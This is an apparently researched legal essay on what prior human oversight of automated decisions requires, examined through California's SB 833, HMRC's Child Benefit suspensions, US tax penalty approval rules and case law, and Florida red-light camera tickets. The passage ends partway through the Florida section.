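# What "human oversight completed before execution" can mean in law for automated systems that initiate material actions

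## What the phrase asks for and what it leaves open

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person watches, checks or approves what software does. An automated system is software that produces an output or starts an action without a person performing each step. Public bodies and companies use these systems to propose tax penalties, ticket drivers, refuse insurance claims, select travellers for searches and pay for goods. Some laws and bills require a strict form of oversight, in which the system may not take a material action until a person has decided on it. A material action is one with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as a penalty, a dismissal or a denial of care, though each law defines the threshold differently. The phrase "human oversight completed before execution" describes this duty. Execution is the moment the action takes effect, which can be well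 after the system proposes it.

No enacted law appears to use the phrase word for word. The nearest wording is in SB 833, a California bill on AI systems that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure such as power and water. The amended text, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), requires a human to monitor the system in real time and to review and approve "any plan or action proposed by the covered AI system before execution".

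CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces the bill's drafts, which became weaker over time. The first only declared an intent to ban AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. A later one required prior approval but exempted existing systems that a pause would destabilise. Under the last, if an agency's own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and it did not become law. Because its duty covered every action, however small, some exception was probably unavoidable. But the exception in the last draft replaced prior approval with later review, and it depended on a finding by the same staff who would otherwise have had to do the approving.

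### A payment that stops on Friday

Suppose a benefits agency runs a system that looks for people who may have lost their entitlement.

1. On Monday night the system flags a payment for suspension.
2. On Tuesday morning the case appears on a clerk's screen.
3. The clerk clicks "approve".
4. The software places the suspension order in a queue.
5. On Friday the payment does not arrive.

Whether the agency completed human oversight before execution depends on when execution happens. If execution is the missed payment on Friday, the clerk's click came three days before it, and a second official who read through the queue on Thursday would also be in time. If nobody can withdraw an order once it is in the queue, the point of no return is on Tuesday, a fraction of a second after the click, so the clerk is in time but the official on Thursday is too late. If the flag itself freezes the account on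 Monday night and the click merely confirms the freeze, the clerk is too late as well, although the agency could still truthfully report that a clerk approved every suspension.

A sensible reading of "before" is therefore the last moment at which a refusal would have kept the payments going. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło draws a similar line in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle. He treats oversight as *ex ante* (in advance) if the person examines the system's output before anyone or anything turns it into concrete action.

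Approval before execution is not enough if the order changes afterwards. Suppose the clerk approves an order on Tuesday that suspends payments for one child. On Wednesday the system takes in new data, recalculates, and issues an order that covers two children and demands repayment of last year's money. Nobody has approved that order. The duty is met only if the clerk approves the final content and any later change sends the case back to the clerk.

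HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, ran a similar process in 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), it used Home Office travel records to find Child Benefit claimants who might have moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK. This removed 12% of the matches before those claimants lost any money. For the rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do first, and moved it to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. Some of the people affected had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland over the land border, so the records showed a departure but no return. The National Audit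 Office estimated that 38% of the cases were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or dropped out because of payroll checks.

Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) quotes a letter in which HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that HMRC takes "no automated decisions" to end entitlement to Child Benefit. That may well be accurate, but parents' payments had already been suspended by the time officials made that decision. Whether such a process meets the requirement depends on what counts as a "material" action. Officials judged eligibility in time if only the legal end of a claim counts, but too late if losing the income also counts, even if an official had opened every enquiry by hand. HMRC has since changed the order of steps. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports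 that claimants now get at least a month to show entitlement, and a further month before officials consider termination.

### What happens if the clerk does nothing

"Oversight" is the least precise word in the phrase. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU institutions, defines it as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. A person could meet this definition without deciding any case before the system acts.

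Practitioners call a human "in the loop" if the process cannot finish without them, "on the loop" if they only monitor it, and "in command" if they decide when and how to use the system. For the benefit case, it is cruder but more useful to ask what happens to the payment if the clerk is out sick.

If the law requires a prior human decision, meaning that a person decides on this particular action before the system executes it, the payment continues until someone approves stopping it. Under monitoring, the payment stops and a supervisor sees it stop, perhaps as one of four hundred lines on a dashboard. Under a power to stop, the payment also stops unless someone uses the power in time. If an order goes out 48 hours after it appears on the screen unless the clerk objects, the clerk has only a power to stop, however the button is labelled.

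It is less clear whether a standing authorisation counts as completed oversight. Suppose a manager signs a rule in January that suspends payments to any claimant who, according to travel records, has been abroad for more than twelve weeks. A person with authority made a decision before execution, but it covered a class of cases, and the manager knew nothing about the claimant who loses money in August. If that counts as completed oversight, nearly every automated system in use meets the requirement, because somebody once approved switching it on.

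After-the-fact review is a person's reconsideration of an action that has already taken effect. It can repair much of the harm, and for reversible actions it may be all that a law can reasonably require, but the person affected has to wait for it. The HMRC rollout began in August. By mid-November, staff had finished about 76% of the enquiries into claims they found eligible, and by the end of December they had finished 93%. HMRC told the National Audit Office that some of the repair was automatic, with payments reinstated this way for around 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November.

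Oversight is "completed" only when someone entitled to refuse the action has said yes or no. A case still open on a screen is not complete, and neither is a message without a reply. The EDPS identifies as mistaken the assumptions that human operators have the authority to decide and that human supervision means there is no automated decision-making. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. By that standard, a clerk who can approve alone but needs a manager's permission to refuse does not really have the authority to decide.

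### Four ways to write the duty

Legislators have at least four forms of words available, and only some of them require a person to decide first.

A law can reserve the act to a human, for example by providing that only an official may suspend a benefit or only a doctor may deny treatment. This requires a human decision before the act, because the system has no legal power to perform it. The system may still do all the preparation, so in practice the dispute is over how much the human must add.

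A statute can make human approval a condition of validity. Software or a junior employee may draw up the order, but it has no legal force unless a designated person has first approved it. The US tax code has a rule of this kind for certain penalties. Such a rule needs no separate sanction, because an unapproved order is invalid. Its weakness is that if the statute sets no deadline for approval, an agency can obtain the signature after the order has affected the claimant but before a court reviews the file.

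Laws can ban sole reliance on a system, as EU data protection law does with some exceptions. The UK had the same ban until February 2026, when new rules under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards, and keeps the ban mainly for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the UK rules concern only "solely" automated processing, which a recital (an explanatory passage, indicative only) explains as "without any human intervention". Read literally, even slight human involvement would take a process outside those rules. LOTI divides the process into three stages, the processing of personal data, profiling and the decision,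 and a person might take part in the first two by correcting an address or setting a threshold without deciding anything. European regulators have partly addressed this by insisting that the human intervention be more than token and come from someone able to change the result. A ban on sole reliance therefore requires a prior human decision only if it is read in this stricter way and no exception lets the system decide alone.

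Finally, they can require developers to build the system so that people *can* oversee it, which is the main approach of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. This does not generally require a human decision before the system acts. Wojdyło argues that irreversible effects are an exception. His example is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and ejects those it suspects of cheating. An ejected student cannot sit the exam again, so an overseer who learns of it afterwards is too late to change the outcome, and a person has to review each ejection before it happens.

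Real drafts mix these forms. SB 833 required agencies to set up a "mechanism" that ensures prior approval. This is an organisational duty, and the bill's operative text did not make an unapproved action void.

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) raises an objection that applies to all four. Green surveyed 41 oversight policies, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises as three kinds: those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that stress human discretion and those that require meaningful human input. Green argues that these policies assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If that assumption is wrong, a human decision can precede every action, as the law requires, without protecting anyone.

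### Approvals with nothing behind them

Rubber-stamping is approving a system's outputs without assessing them. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except for a human who only stamps the result. Companies add the human partly to escape rules that apply only to full automation. Wagner told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the process looks automated except that somebody looks it over for "three to five seconds".

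One of Wagner's cases is Facebook's outsourced content moderation. The moderators made thousands of decisions a day, with a few seconds for each item. One algorithm chose which complaints they saw, and another checked their answers for consistency. Wagner doubts that the moderators were decision makers in any real sense.

The article gives seven signs of quasi-automation. The first six are that the operator has little time, is poorly qualified for the task, gets little support, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, and either cannot change the outcome or hardly ever does. The seventh is heavy personal liability. Wagner thinks an organisation that blames a person with no control may be keeping that person around for that purpose, although one might expect liability to make people careful.

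These indicators have no thresholds, and the one about rarely changing the outcome can be interpreted only alongside the system's error rate. A clerk who approves 99% of proposals may not be checking them, or may be working with a system that is right 99% of the time. In HMRC's travel data, more than half the matches turned out to be eligible or dropped out on payroll checks, so a clerk who approved everything would have been plainly failing.

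Automation bias differs from rubber-stamping. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, and experiments have found that it affects people who do review the case. The clerk opens the file, sees recent payslips from a Belfast employer, and trusts the flag anyway. The ICO names automation bias as one cause of review that is not meaningful. A court would probably not treat the two faults equally, because a claimant can say that no human decision took place when a clerk rubber-stamps the flag, but that is much harder to say when a biased clerk has read the file and made a bad decision.

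### Five questions for every case

Two recent legal analyses nearly agree on what a real decision requires. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), proposes four conditions of effective control: relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, call for information, authority and time, all before harm occurs. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately, as a matter of evidence. That seems right, because if a review was empty, a perfect log of it would only prove that. Applied to the benefit case, the conditions become five questions.

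1. Who decides? It might be the clerk, a manager or a contractor's employee, and whoever it is must be free to refuse as well as to approve.
2. On what? The decision may concern this claimant or a whole class of claimants, and the order as it finally went out or an earlier draft.
3. By when? The answer has to name a moment, such as the flag, the entry into the queue or the missed payment, and say whether a refusal just before it would still have worked.
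4. With what information and power? The clerk needs to see the payslips as well as the flag, with enough time to read them and a working way to stop the order.
5. How is it shown? Somebody has to produce a review record, the stored evidence of who decided, on what material, when and with what result. If there is none, the case turns on the burden of proof: either the agency must show that the clerk decided, or the claimant must show that nobody did.

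## US tax penalties that a supervisor must approve in writing

Under section 6751(b) of the US tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who made the "initial determination of such assessment" has personally approved it in writing. A higher official designated by the Treasury can approve it instead. Courts have disagreed for about ten years over when the approval must be given.

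Congress added the rule in 1998. According to the IRS's proposed regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2023), a Senate committee was concerned that the IRS sometimes imposed penalties without a supervisor's approval. The committee wanted penalties imposed only "where appropriate and not as a bargaining chip".

The approval requirement may be meant to stop agents from threatening penalties to win concessions. For example, an agent might mention a 20% penalty during a dispute over a deduction, and the taxpayer might give up the deduction to avoid the penalty, without any supervisor learning of the threat. To prevent that, the supervisor has to sign before the agent can mention the penalty. But if the aim is to ensure that penalties are appropriate, a later signature may be better, because the supervisor can then read the taxpayer's response. Much of the case law is a dispute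 between these two aims, though the appeals courts have mostly argued from the statute's wording.

When an agent in an ordinary audit concludes that the taxpayer owes more tax and a penalty, the IRS sends a "30-day letter", which proposes both and offers an appeal inside the agency. If the two sides still disagree, the IRS mails a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer has 90 days to take the case to the US Tax Court. The last step is assessment, the formal recording of the debt, which allows the IRS to start collecting.

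### Before what?

The statute's only deadline for the supervisor's approval is assessment, when the IRS records the debt. In *Graev* (2016), a majority of the Tax Court read this literally and accepted approval at any time before assessment.

This reading lets a supervisor approve a penalty between the notice of deficiency and the assessment, when a refusal could no longer stop it. After the IRS mails the notice, it assesses the penalty automatically if the taxpayer does nothing, and if the taxpayer goes to court, the judge decides. For that reason the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected *Graev* in *Chai* (2017). It held that approval must come while the supervisor still has discretion to give or withhold it, which means no later than the notice of deficiency. As with the clerk and the suspended benefit, the test is whether a refusal could still have stopped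 the action. The Tax Court adopted the *Chai* holding in December 2017.

The Tax Court then moved the deadline earlier. In *Clay* (2019), the supervisor had signed before the notice of deficiency but after the 30-day letter, which the court held was too late. In *Belair Woods* (2020), the court required approval before the IRS "formally communicates" to the taxpayer an "unequivocal decision" to assert the penalty. These rulings make sense if the danger is that the IRS will use penalties as leverage in bargaining, since a letter threatening a penalty can put pressure on a taxpayer even if no supervisor has seen it.

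Several appeals courts declined to follow the Tax Court's rule. In *Laidlaw's* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, pointed out that the statute does not mention communication with the taxpayer. The court required approval before the penalty is assessed or, if earlier, before the supervisor loses discretion over whether to approve it. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Kroner* (2022) that approval before assessment was enough. It left open whether the supervisor must still have discretion, because nobody disputed that the supervisor in that case had it. The Tax Court kept applying its own rule to cases from regions whose appeals courts had not ruled, so for a while a penalty's validity could depend on where the taxpayer lived.

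Judge Berzon's dissent in *Laidlaw's* proposed a deadline between these positions. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) says the dissent would have required approval before an "operative decision", meaning one that will take effect unless the taxpayer objects. This test is attractive because it depends on what will happen if nobody objects, rather than on how formal a letter sounds.

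The Treasury tried to settle the matter by regulation. The final text, the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), sets three deadlines:

- If the penalty is in a notice of deficiency, the supervisor must approve it on or before the day the IRS mails the notice.
- If the IRS first raises the penalty in the Tax Court, the supervisor must approve it by the day the IRS asks the court to impose it.
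- For penalties that the taxpayer cannot contest in the Tax Court before assessment, any time before assessment will do.

The regulations apply to penalties assessed on or after 23 December 2024, including penalties in disputes that were already in progress on that date.

All of these rules protect people only from assessment. The Department of Justice cites *Wells Fargo* (2020), in which the Eighth Circuit held that section 6751(b) did not apply to a penalty the government collected as an offset in a refund lawsuit. The government had never assessed the penalty, so no supervisor had to approve it.

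### One audit under seven rules

Take an invented audit with four dates.

1. On 12 January the agent writes to the taxpayer's accountant that she is recommending a 20% penalty and that others at the IRS will decide.
2. On 9 February the IRS sends the 30-day letter, which includes the penalty.
3. On 1 June it mails the notice of deficiency.
4. On 14 September, since the taxpayer has not gone to court, it assesses the penalty.

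The columns below give five days on which the supervisor might have signed. The last row covers a bill that the House of Representatives passed in December 2025.

| Rule | 8 January | 20 January | 16 March | 20 July | 21 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Graev* (2016) | valid | valid | valid | valid | too late |
| *Chai* (2017) | valid | valid | valid | too late | too late |
| *Clay* (2019) and *Belair Woods* (2020) | valid | valid | too late | too late | too late |
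| *Laidlaw's* (2022) | valid | valid | valid | probably too late | too late |
| *Kroner* (2022) | valid | valid | valid | open | too late |
| Regulations (2024) | valid | valid | valid | too late | too late |
| House bill (2025) | valid | too late | too late | too late | too late |

The entry for *Laidlaw's* in July is only "probably" because that case involved a penalty with no notice of deficiency. The Ninth Circuit remarked that a notice could limit a supervisor's discretion, but the court did not have to decide the point.

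Bernard Swift, a Texas doctor, deducted more than $6 million in premiums paid to insurance companies he had set up. On 31 December 2015, an IRS agent wrote to his lawyer "recommending" a 20% penalty. The agent's supervisor signed the approval on 4 January 2016, and the notice of deficiency followed on 15 March. The Tax Court upheld the penalty even under its own strict rule, because it found the letter too tentative to count as a formal decision. The Fifth Circuit also upheld the penalty in July 2025, but it adopted the rule from *Laidlaw's* instead. The Supreme Court declined to hear Swift's appeal on 20 April 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, 2026). A week later, it declined to hear a similar argument from a couple with a $345,000 penalty (Lucero, *Justices Won't Hear Couple's IRS Penalty Approval Fight*, 2026).

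The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* would require approval before the IRS sends "any written communication with respect to such penalty". Swift would have won under this bill, because a tentative letter is a written communication. The House passed the bill on 1 December 2025, but it had not become law as of May 2026. The IRS's codified regulation, *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*, still had its December 2024 wording in August 2026.

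The Treasury had good arguments against the Tax Court's deadline. Agents could not easily tell which letter expressed an "unequivocal" decision, since a taxpayer can send new evidence and change the supervisor's mind until the notice of deficiency goes out. A deadline that depends on a letter also would not stop an agent from bargaining orally. The IRS complained that the Tax Court had struck down penalties without finding bargaining in any of those cases. In *Becker* (2018), the court called the taxpayer's fraud "evident" and indicated that it would normally have upheld the fraud penalty, but the supervisor had approved it too late.

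None of this shows that a late deadline prevents bargaining, and an example in the final regulations suggests it may not. In the example, an agent sends a taxpayer a report that includes a penalty, and the taxpayer signs it and agrees to pay. The supervisor approves the penalty only after that, and the IRS treats the approval as valid because it has not yet assessed anything. If the agent had used the penalty as leverage, the leverage would already have worked. The supervisor could still refuse a plainly wrong penalty, so the late deadline serves the committee's other aim, but it gives up most of the protection against bargaining.

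### Penalties that no person touches

The approval rule has never covered every penalty. The statute exempts several charges by name, including those for filing late, paying late and underpaying estimated tax. It also exempts "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

The leading case on those words is the U.S. Tax Court's *Craig S. Walquist et ux. v. Commissioner* (2019). The Walquists reported $94,114 of income for 2014, then subtracted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment pay. IRS software compared their return with what third parties had reported and calculated $13,832 in unpaid tax. That was above the legal threshold for a "substantial understatement", so the program added a 20% penalty of $2,766. It generated a 30-day letter on 26 July 2017. When the couple did not reply,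 it generated and issued a notice of deficiency on 30 August, without any human examiner having reviewed the penalty.

The court held that nobody had to. It gave several reasons:

- On the plain text, a program had applied a fixed rate above a numerical threshold, which is automatic calculation by any ordinary meaning.
- The penalty resembled the charges that Congress had exempted by name, which computers also work out by formula.
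- If this penalty did not fall within the exception, it was hard to think of one that would.
- A penalty that no human being ever reviewed could hardly be a bargaining chip.
- The statute calls for approval by the supervisor of the "individual" who made the determination. There was no such individual, and the judge declined to go looking for the computer's supervisor, quoting *King Lear*: "that way madness lies".

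This is a convincing reading of the statute, but the point about bargaining addresses only half of what the Senate committee wanted. Although a program cannot bargain, it can make mistakes. This one calculated the tax on income reported by third parties without allowing for income the couple had in effect declared. After the couple went to court, the IRS cut the unpaid tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. A supervisor might also have missed the mistake, but no one was assigned to look for it. The Department of Justice itself, quoting *Kroner*, describes supervisory approval as a check against "the imposition of erroneous penalties".

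In 2017, Nina Olson objected to automated negligence penalties. She was then the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. Negligence depends on whether someone made a reasonable attempt to comply, which software that matches income records can't assess. The IRS considers a person's circumstances only if they write in to complain. Olson argued that people who acted in good faith therefore have to take "extra, burdensome steps" to get rid of arbitrary penalties.

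A few weeks after the Walquist decision, a small company appeared to argue in the U.S. Tax Court that no computer could judge whether a late return had "reasonable cause", which the law accepts as an excuse (*ATL & Sons Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2019). The company had filed its return almost six months late, and an IRS computer had charged it $195 a month for each of its two shareholders, $2,340 in all.

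The court replied that nearly all the charges Congress exempted by name have some similar excuse, so the possibility of an excuse cannot be the reason human approval is required. The taxpayer must raise the excuse, since the IRS often has no way of knowing the facts. The court thought Olson was describing what the law ought to be. Its reply was fair in a case about lateness, where the program needs only two dates and the number of shareholders, but it did not answer Olson's own example. The court expressly left open whether a computer could "automatically calculate" a penalty for negligence.

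The 2024 regulations appear to settle that question in the IRS's favour. They treat a penalty as automatically calculated if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it, and they make no exception for penalties that depend on a person's conduct. Some commenters on the draft said that certain penalties should always require approval. The IRS answered that whether to automate a penalty was outside the scope of the regulations.

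The exemption no longer applies if the taxpayer disputes the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the response before the notice of deficiency or the assessment. A supervisor must then approve the penalty. In one of the regulations' examples, a taxpayer writes back only to ask for more time, and the penalty remains exempt. One commenter asked what would happen if the IRS ignored a taxpayer's objection. The IRS replied that its own policy should prevent this, but that even then the penalty would need no approval, because there would be no employee whose supervisor could give it.

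Section 6751(b) requires a supervisor to approve a penalty when an employee takes part in the process, so an agency can avoid the requirement by removing the employee. This is close to the reverse of European data protection law, under which full automation triggers the main protection. Congress probably did not intend to create an incentive to automate, since in 1998 it was thinking about simple arithmetic. But the requirement depends on a human subordinate having proposed something, and any law written that way will stop applying once software makes the proposals.

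### A signature is enough

When the duty applies, it is easy to satisfy. Under the IRS regulations, approval can be any writing, on paper or electronic, that shows the supervisor's assent. It needs no particular form, wording or signature. A supervisor who signs a cover memo that sends the file to the appeals office has approved the penalty described in it. Before the regulations, courts had already accepted a rubber stamp in place of a handwritten signature, and a signature on a different page from the penalty.

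The regulations also define "immediate supervisor" broadly. Anyone whose job includes reviewing the employee's penalty proposals may sign, so two managers on a large audit may both qualify. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Fines' Supervisory Review Blessed by Bipartisan House Vote* (2025) reports that Representative Glenn Grothman, the sponsor of the House bill, argued that this improperly widened the group of officials who can approve penalties. His bill would limit the role to the person to whom the employee actually reports, according to White & Case's *Courts and Congress say IRS must approve civil tax penalties in writing*.

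The IRS can still impose a penalty that one supervisor declined to approve if another supervisor later approves it. In another example from the regulations, an agent recommends a negligence penalty, but her supervisor does not approve it because the facts need more work and time is short. The taxpayer later goes to court over the rest of the bill. An IRS lawyer reviews the file, proposes the same penalty and gets approval from her own supervisor, and the penalty is valid.

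The clearest ruling on whether the supervisor has to think about the case is the U.S. Tax Court's *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The IRS had rejected the company's claimed capital loss of $651.2 million and added a penalty of about $45.6 million. The supervisor, Richard Guastello, approved the penalty four times in the spring of 2017. He digitally signed the agent's draft on the day he received it, signed a worksheet ten days later, initialled a penalty form on 21 April, and then signed the 30-day letter of 15 May.

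The company accepted that all four approvals were in time but complained that they were "bare signatures" with no meaningful review behind them. It pointed to a step in the worksheet that asked whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its return. The company had used a different form, so the agent correctly ticked "No". Under the worksheet's instructions, that answer meant skipping the next step, which asked whether the company had a reasonable basis for its position. If it had a reasonable basis and had properly disclosed the facts, it would have owed no penalty. The company argued that the worksheet had therefore led both men to skip the only question that mattered.

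The court refused to examine the quality of the review. It said that section 6751(b) requires a supervisor's written approval, regardless of how much time or effort the supervisor spends on it. The approval has to be meaningful only in the sense that it must come early enough to make a difference. The company had also relied on the general US statute under which courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The court held that this statute does not govern such cases, and added that a supervisor's approval is not a final decision because the IRS can still drop the penalty afterwards.

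Guastello does not seem to have been rubber-stamping. The court also held, in case it was wrong about the law, that the file showed a reasoned decision. A Treasury regulation required one of the two named forms, so it was correct to skip the step on the worksheet. Guastello had also met the company's representatives, and his handwritten notes recorded their argument. But the main holding does not depend on these facts, so a supervisor who approved fifty penalties in ten minutes without opening a file would apparently satisfy the statute too.

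Taxpayers also have little chance to find out what a supervisor did. When an individual contests a penalty in the Tax Court, the IRS must produce evidence that a supervisor approved it, but a corporation must raise the lack of approval itself. In both cases, a written approval is usually enough to show that the IRS complied. In *Thompson* (2022), the taxpayer wanted to cross-examine the agent and his supervisor, and the Tax Court called this "immaterial and wholly irrelevant" because the written approval was already in the record.

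### When the date is false

If a court will not ask how a supervisor decided to approve a penalty, the approval's validity depends almost entirely on the date beside the signature, and in *LakePoint Land II* (2023) that date was false.

The case concerned a syndicated conservation easement. In these deals, investors buy land together, give up the right to develop it as a gift to a charity, and deduct the claimed value of the gift from their taxable income. The IRS considers the deductions excessive and has examined or litigated more than 1,200 such deals. According to TIGTA's *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026), an audit by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, the Tax Court concluded that a supervisor had backdated the approval on the form that records penalty decisions. The IRS had also given the court an untrue declaration about when the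 supervisor signed. The court found that IRS lawyers knew or should have known the declaration was untrue and did not correct it in time. It held the IRS liable for monetary sanctions.

In August 2023 the IRS and its lawyers began checking 1,268 easement cases for the same problem, 829 of them before the Tax Court and 439 still inside the agency. They found 13 failures, all among the court cases. In seven, someone had backdated the approval, and the IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties. In the other six, staff had added an alternative penalty after the supervisor approved the main one, and the IRS withdrew the addition. As with the benefit order that changes after the clerk has approved it, a supervisor had signed in these six cases, but the approval did not cover the penalty added later.

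TIGTA agreed with the IRS about the 13 failures. It then examined all 439 cases still inside the agency, in which the IRS had found no failures. In six, TIGTA could not confirm that a supervisor had approved the penalty before the agent's report went to the taxpayer, because the explanatory letters were missing from the files. The IRS replied that other documents showed compliance and that its rules do not require it to keep signed copies of those letters. TIGTA still counted the six as exceptions. It also found several versions of penalty forms with identical digital signatures.

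Thirteen of the 829 cases failed, or about 1.6%, but that should not be taken as a rate for the IRS as a whole because the review covered only one type of deal. The count for the court cases also appears to come mainly from the IRS's own review, since TIGTA describes re-examining only the 13 that failed. This kind of review also finds only false dates that leave a trace. IRS lawyers found from the properties of electronic files that someone had edited penalty forms after a supervisor signed them digitally, without a new signature, and this contributed to the decision to concede penalties in six of the 13 cases. The same check would not detect a backdated ink signature, which has no file properties.

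TIGTA suggests that a manager may be tempted to make an approval look timely when an agent proposes a penalty late, after discussing it with the taxpayer. The shifting deadlines probably made this problem worse. Some of these approvals might have been valid with their true dates under the rule that the appeals courts later adopted, but the published audit does not give the dates needed to check.

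The IRS blamed employees who had not followed its policies and procedures. It also said it had lacked clear and consistent rules on when a supervisor must approve a penalty. TIGTA put more weight on the missing guidance, and found that the IRS had no policy against backdating, which made discipline harder. The employees involved received anything from counselling letters to written reprimands, although TIGTA thought other categories of misconduct, with punishments up to dismissal, could have applied.

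The IRS accepted all five of TIGTA's recommendations. It agreed to tell staff that backdating is not appropriate and that they must date approvals when they give them. It also agreed to bring its penalty procedures into line with the regulations and to promote digital approvals. Its lawyers would have to verify approval in every case before the Tax Court, and a review would follow whenever a court sanctioned them.

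Digital approval remains optional, however. After *LakePoint*, commenters on the draft regulations asked the IRS to require electronic signatures with software-generated timestamps. Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025) connects this request to the backdating in that case. The IRS agreed that timestamps might be good practice but refused to require them, reasoning that the statute requires only written approval and that extra formalities would let taxpayers escape penalties they deserved. The IRS may be right about the statute, but the seven backdated approvals cost it more than $68 million in penalties, and a reliable record of when each supervisor signed would at least have shown which approvals were in time.

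## Florida traffic-camera tickets that an officer must decide

Under Florida's red-light camera law, only a police officer or a "traffic infraction enforcement officer", a trained employee of the police or sheriff, may issue a ticket. The law therefore lacks the gap that lets automated tax penalties escape review. Between 2014 and 2018, Florida's courts had to decide how much a contractor and its software could do before the officer was no longer really the one issuing the ticket.

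The Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act of 2010 lets cities authorise an officer "to issue a traffic citation" based on camera images. It adds that this "does not prohibit a review of information" from the camera by "an authorized employee or agent" of the city before the officer issues the citation. The legislature did not define "review".

### From the camera to the mailbox

The three cities in the main cases, Hollywood, Aventura and Oldsmar, used the same contractor, American Traffic Solutions (ATS). Two appeals court opinions describe the process in detail, Judge Wallace's in *City of Oldsmar v. Tammy Vo Trinh* (2016) and Judge Logue's in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016).

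1. A car crosses the stop line on red. The camera takes one photograph of the car behind the line, another of it in the intersection, and a twelve-second video.
2. An ATS employee checks that the images are usable and sorts the event, under the city's written rules, into a "working" queue for the police or a "non-working" queue. The software looks up the car's registered owner.
3. An officer logs in, watches the video and clicks "accept" if there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a violation occurred.
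4. ATS's system prints and mails a notice of violation.
5. If the owner does not pay, send an affidavit or ask for a hearing within 60 days, the system produces a traffic citation with the officer's electronic signature and badge number. It then mails the citation and sends a copy to the court.

In 2014 the fine was $158 on the notice and $264 on the citation, according to FlaglerLive, a local news site. The officer clicks once, at step 3, and sees neither document before it goes out.

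### A click that did not save the ticket

Eric Arem received a traffic-camera citation in Hollywood after an officer clicked "accept". The county court dismissed the citation because the city had delegated too much to its contractor, American Traffic Solutions. In April 2014 the Fourth District Court of Appeal, which covers part of south-east Florida, reinstated it. The contractor's press release on Cision, *Florida Appeals Court Upholds American Traffic Solutions Role in Red-Light Running Violation*, quotes the majority as satisfied that an officer "makes the decision to issue the citation". Judge Mark Klingensmith dissented. He thought the officer merely went along with the contractor, according to *Florida Appellate Court Backs Red Light Cameras*, a report on TheNewspaper.com.

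Six months later, on rehearing, the court unanimously reversed itself on the same facts in *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), in an opinion by Klingensmith. In June, the Florida Supreme Court had ruled in another camera case that state law bars cities from making their own traffic rules without express authority from the legislature. According to *Respondent's Answer Brief on Jurisdiction*, by Arem's lawyer, Arslanian (2015), the appeals court applied that ruling and found that the legislature had expressly allowed vendors to review images but not to issue citations.

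The appeals court relied heavily on the contract to show that ATS was the real decision-maker. The contract said ATS would "make the initial determination that the image meets the requirements of the Ordinance". ATS did not send the officer images that it thought fell short, so it chose which cases the officer saw. It also obtained the owner's details, created the citation, mailed it and sent it to the court. The appeals court wrote that the officer "merely acquiesces in the vendor's decision to issue the citation".

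The court held that the citation was "void at its inception". This mattered because, as Arslanian explains, a ticket issued by someone without authority cannot be repaired, so the driver wins without showing any harm. If the proper officer issues a ticket with a procedural defect, the driver has to show that the defect caused harm. The Florida Supreme Court refused the city's request for review in a short order, *City of Hollywood vs. Eric Arem* (2015).

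Wallace later doubted that the court had made a factual finding that Hollywood's officers did not review the images for themselves. The officer who issued the ticket had testified, but apparently nobody from ATS had, and the court seems to have inferred much of the process from the contract. If Wallace is right, *Arem* is weak evidence of rubber-stamping in Hollywood and is better read as a ruling that an officer who can choose only from a private company's selection is not the one deciding.

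### Aventura's four conditions

Luis Torres Jimenez turned right on red at an Aventura intersection where a sign forbade it, and did not deny it. Aventura's original 2008 contract contained the clause that made Hollywood's ticket invalid. The city replaced that contract in July 2010, just after the Act took effect. The new contract let ATS decide only whether to forward images, and made issuing a notice the officer's "sole, unilateral and exclusive decision".

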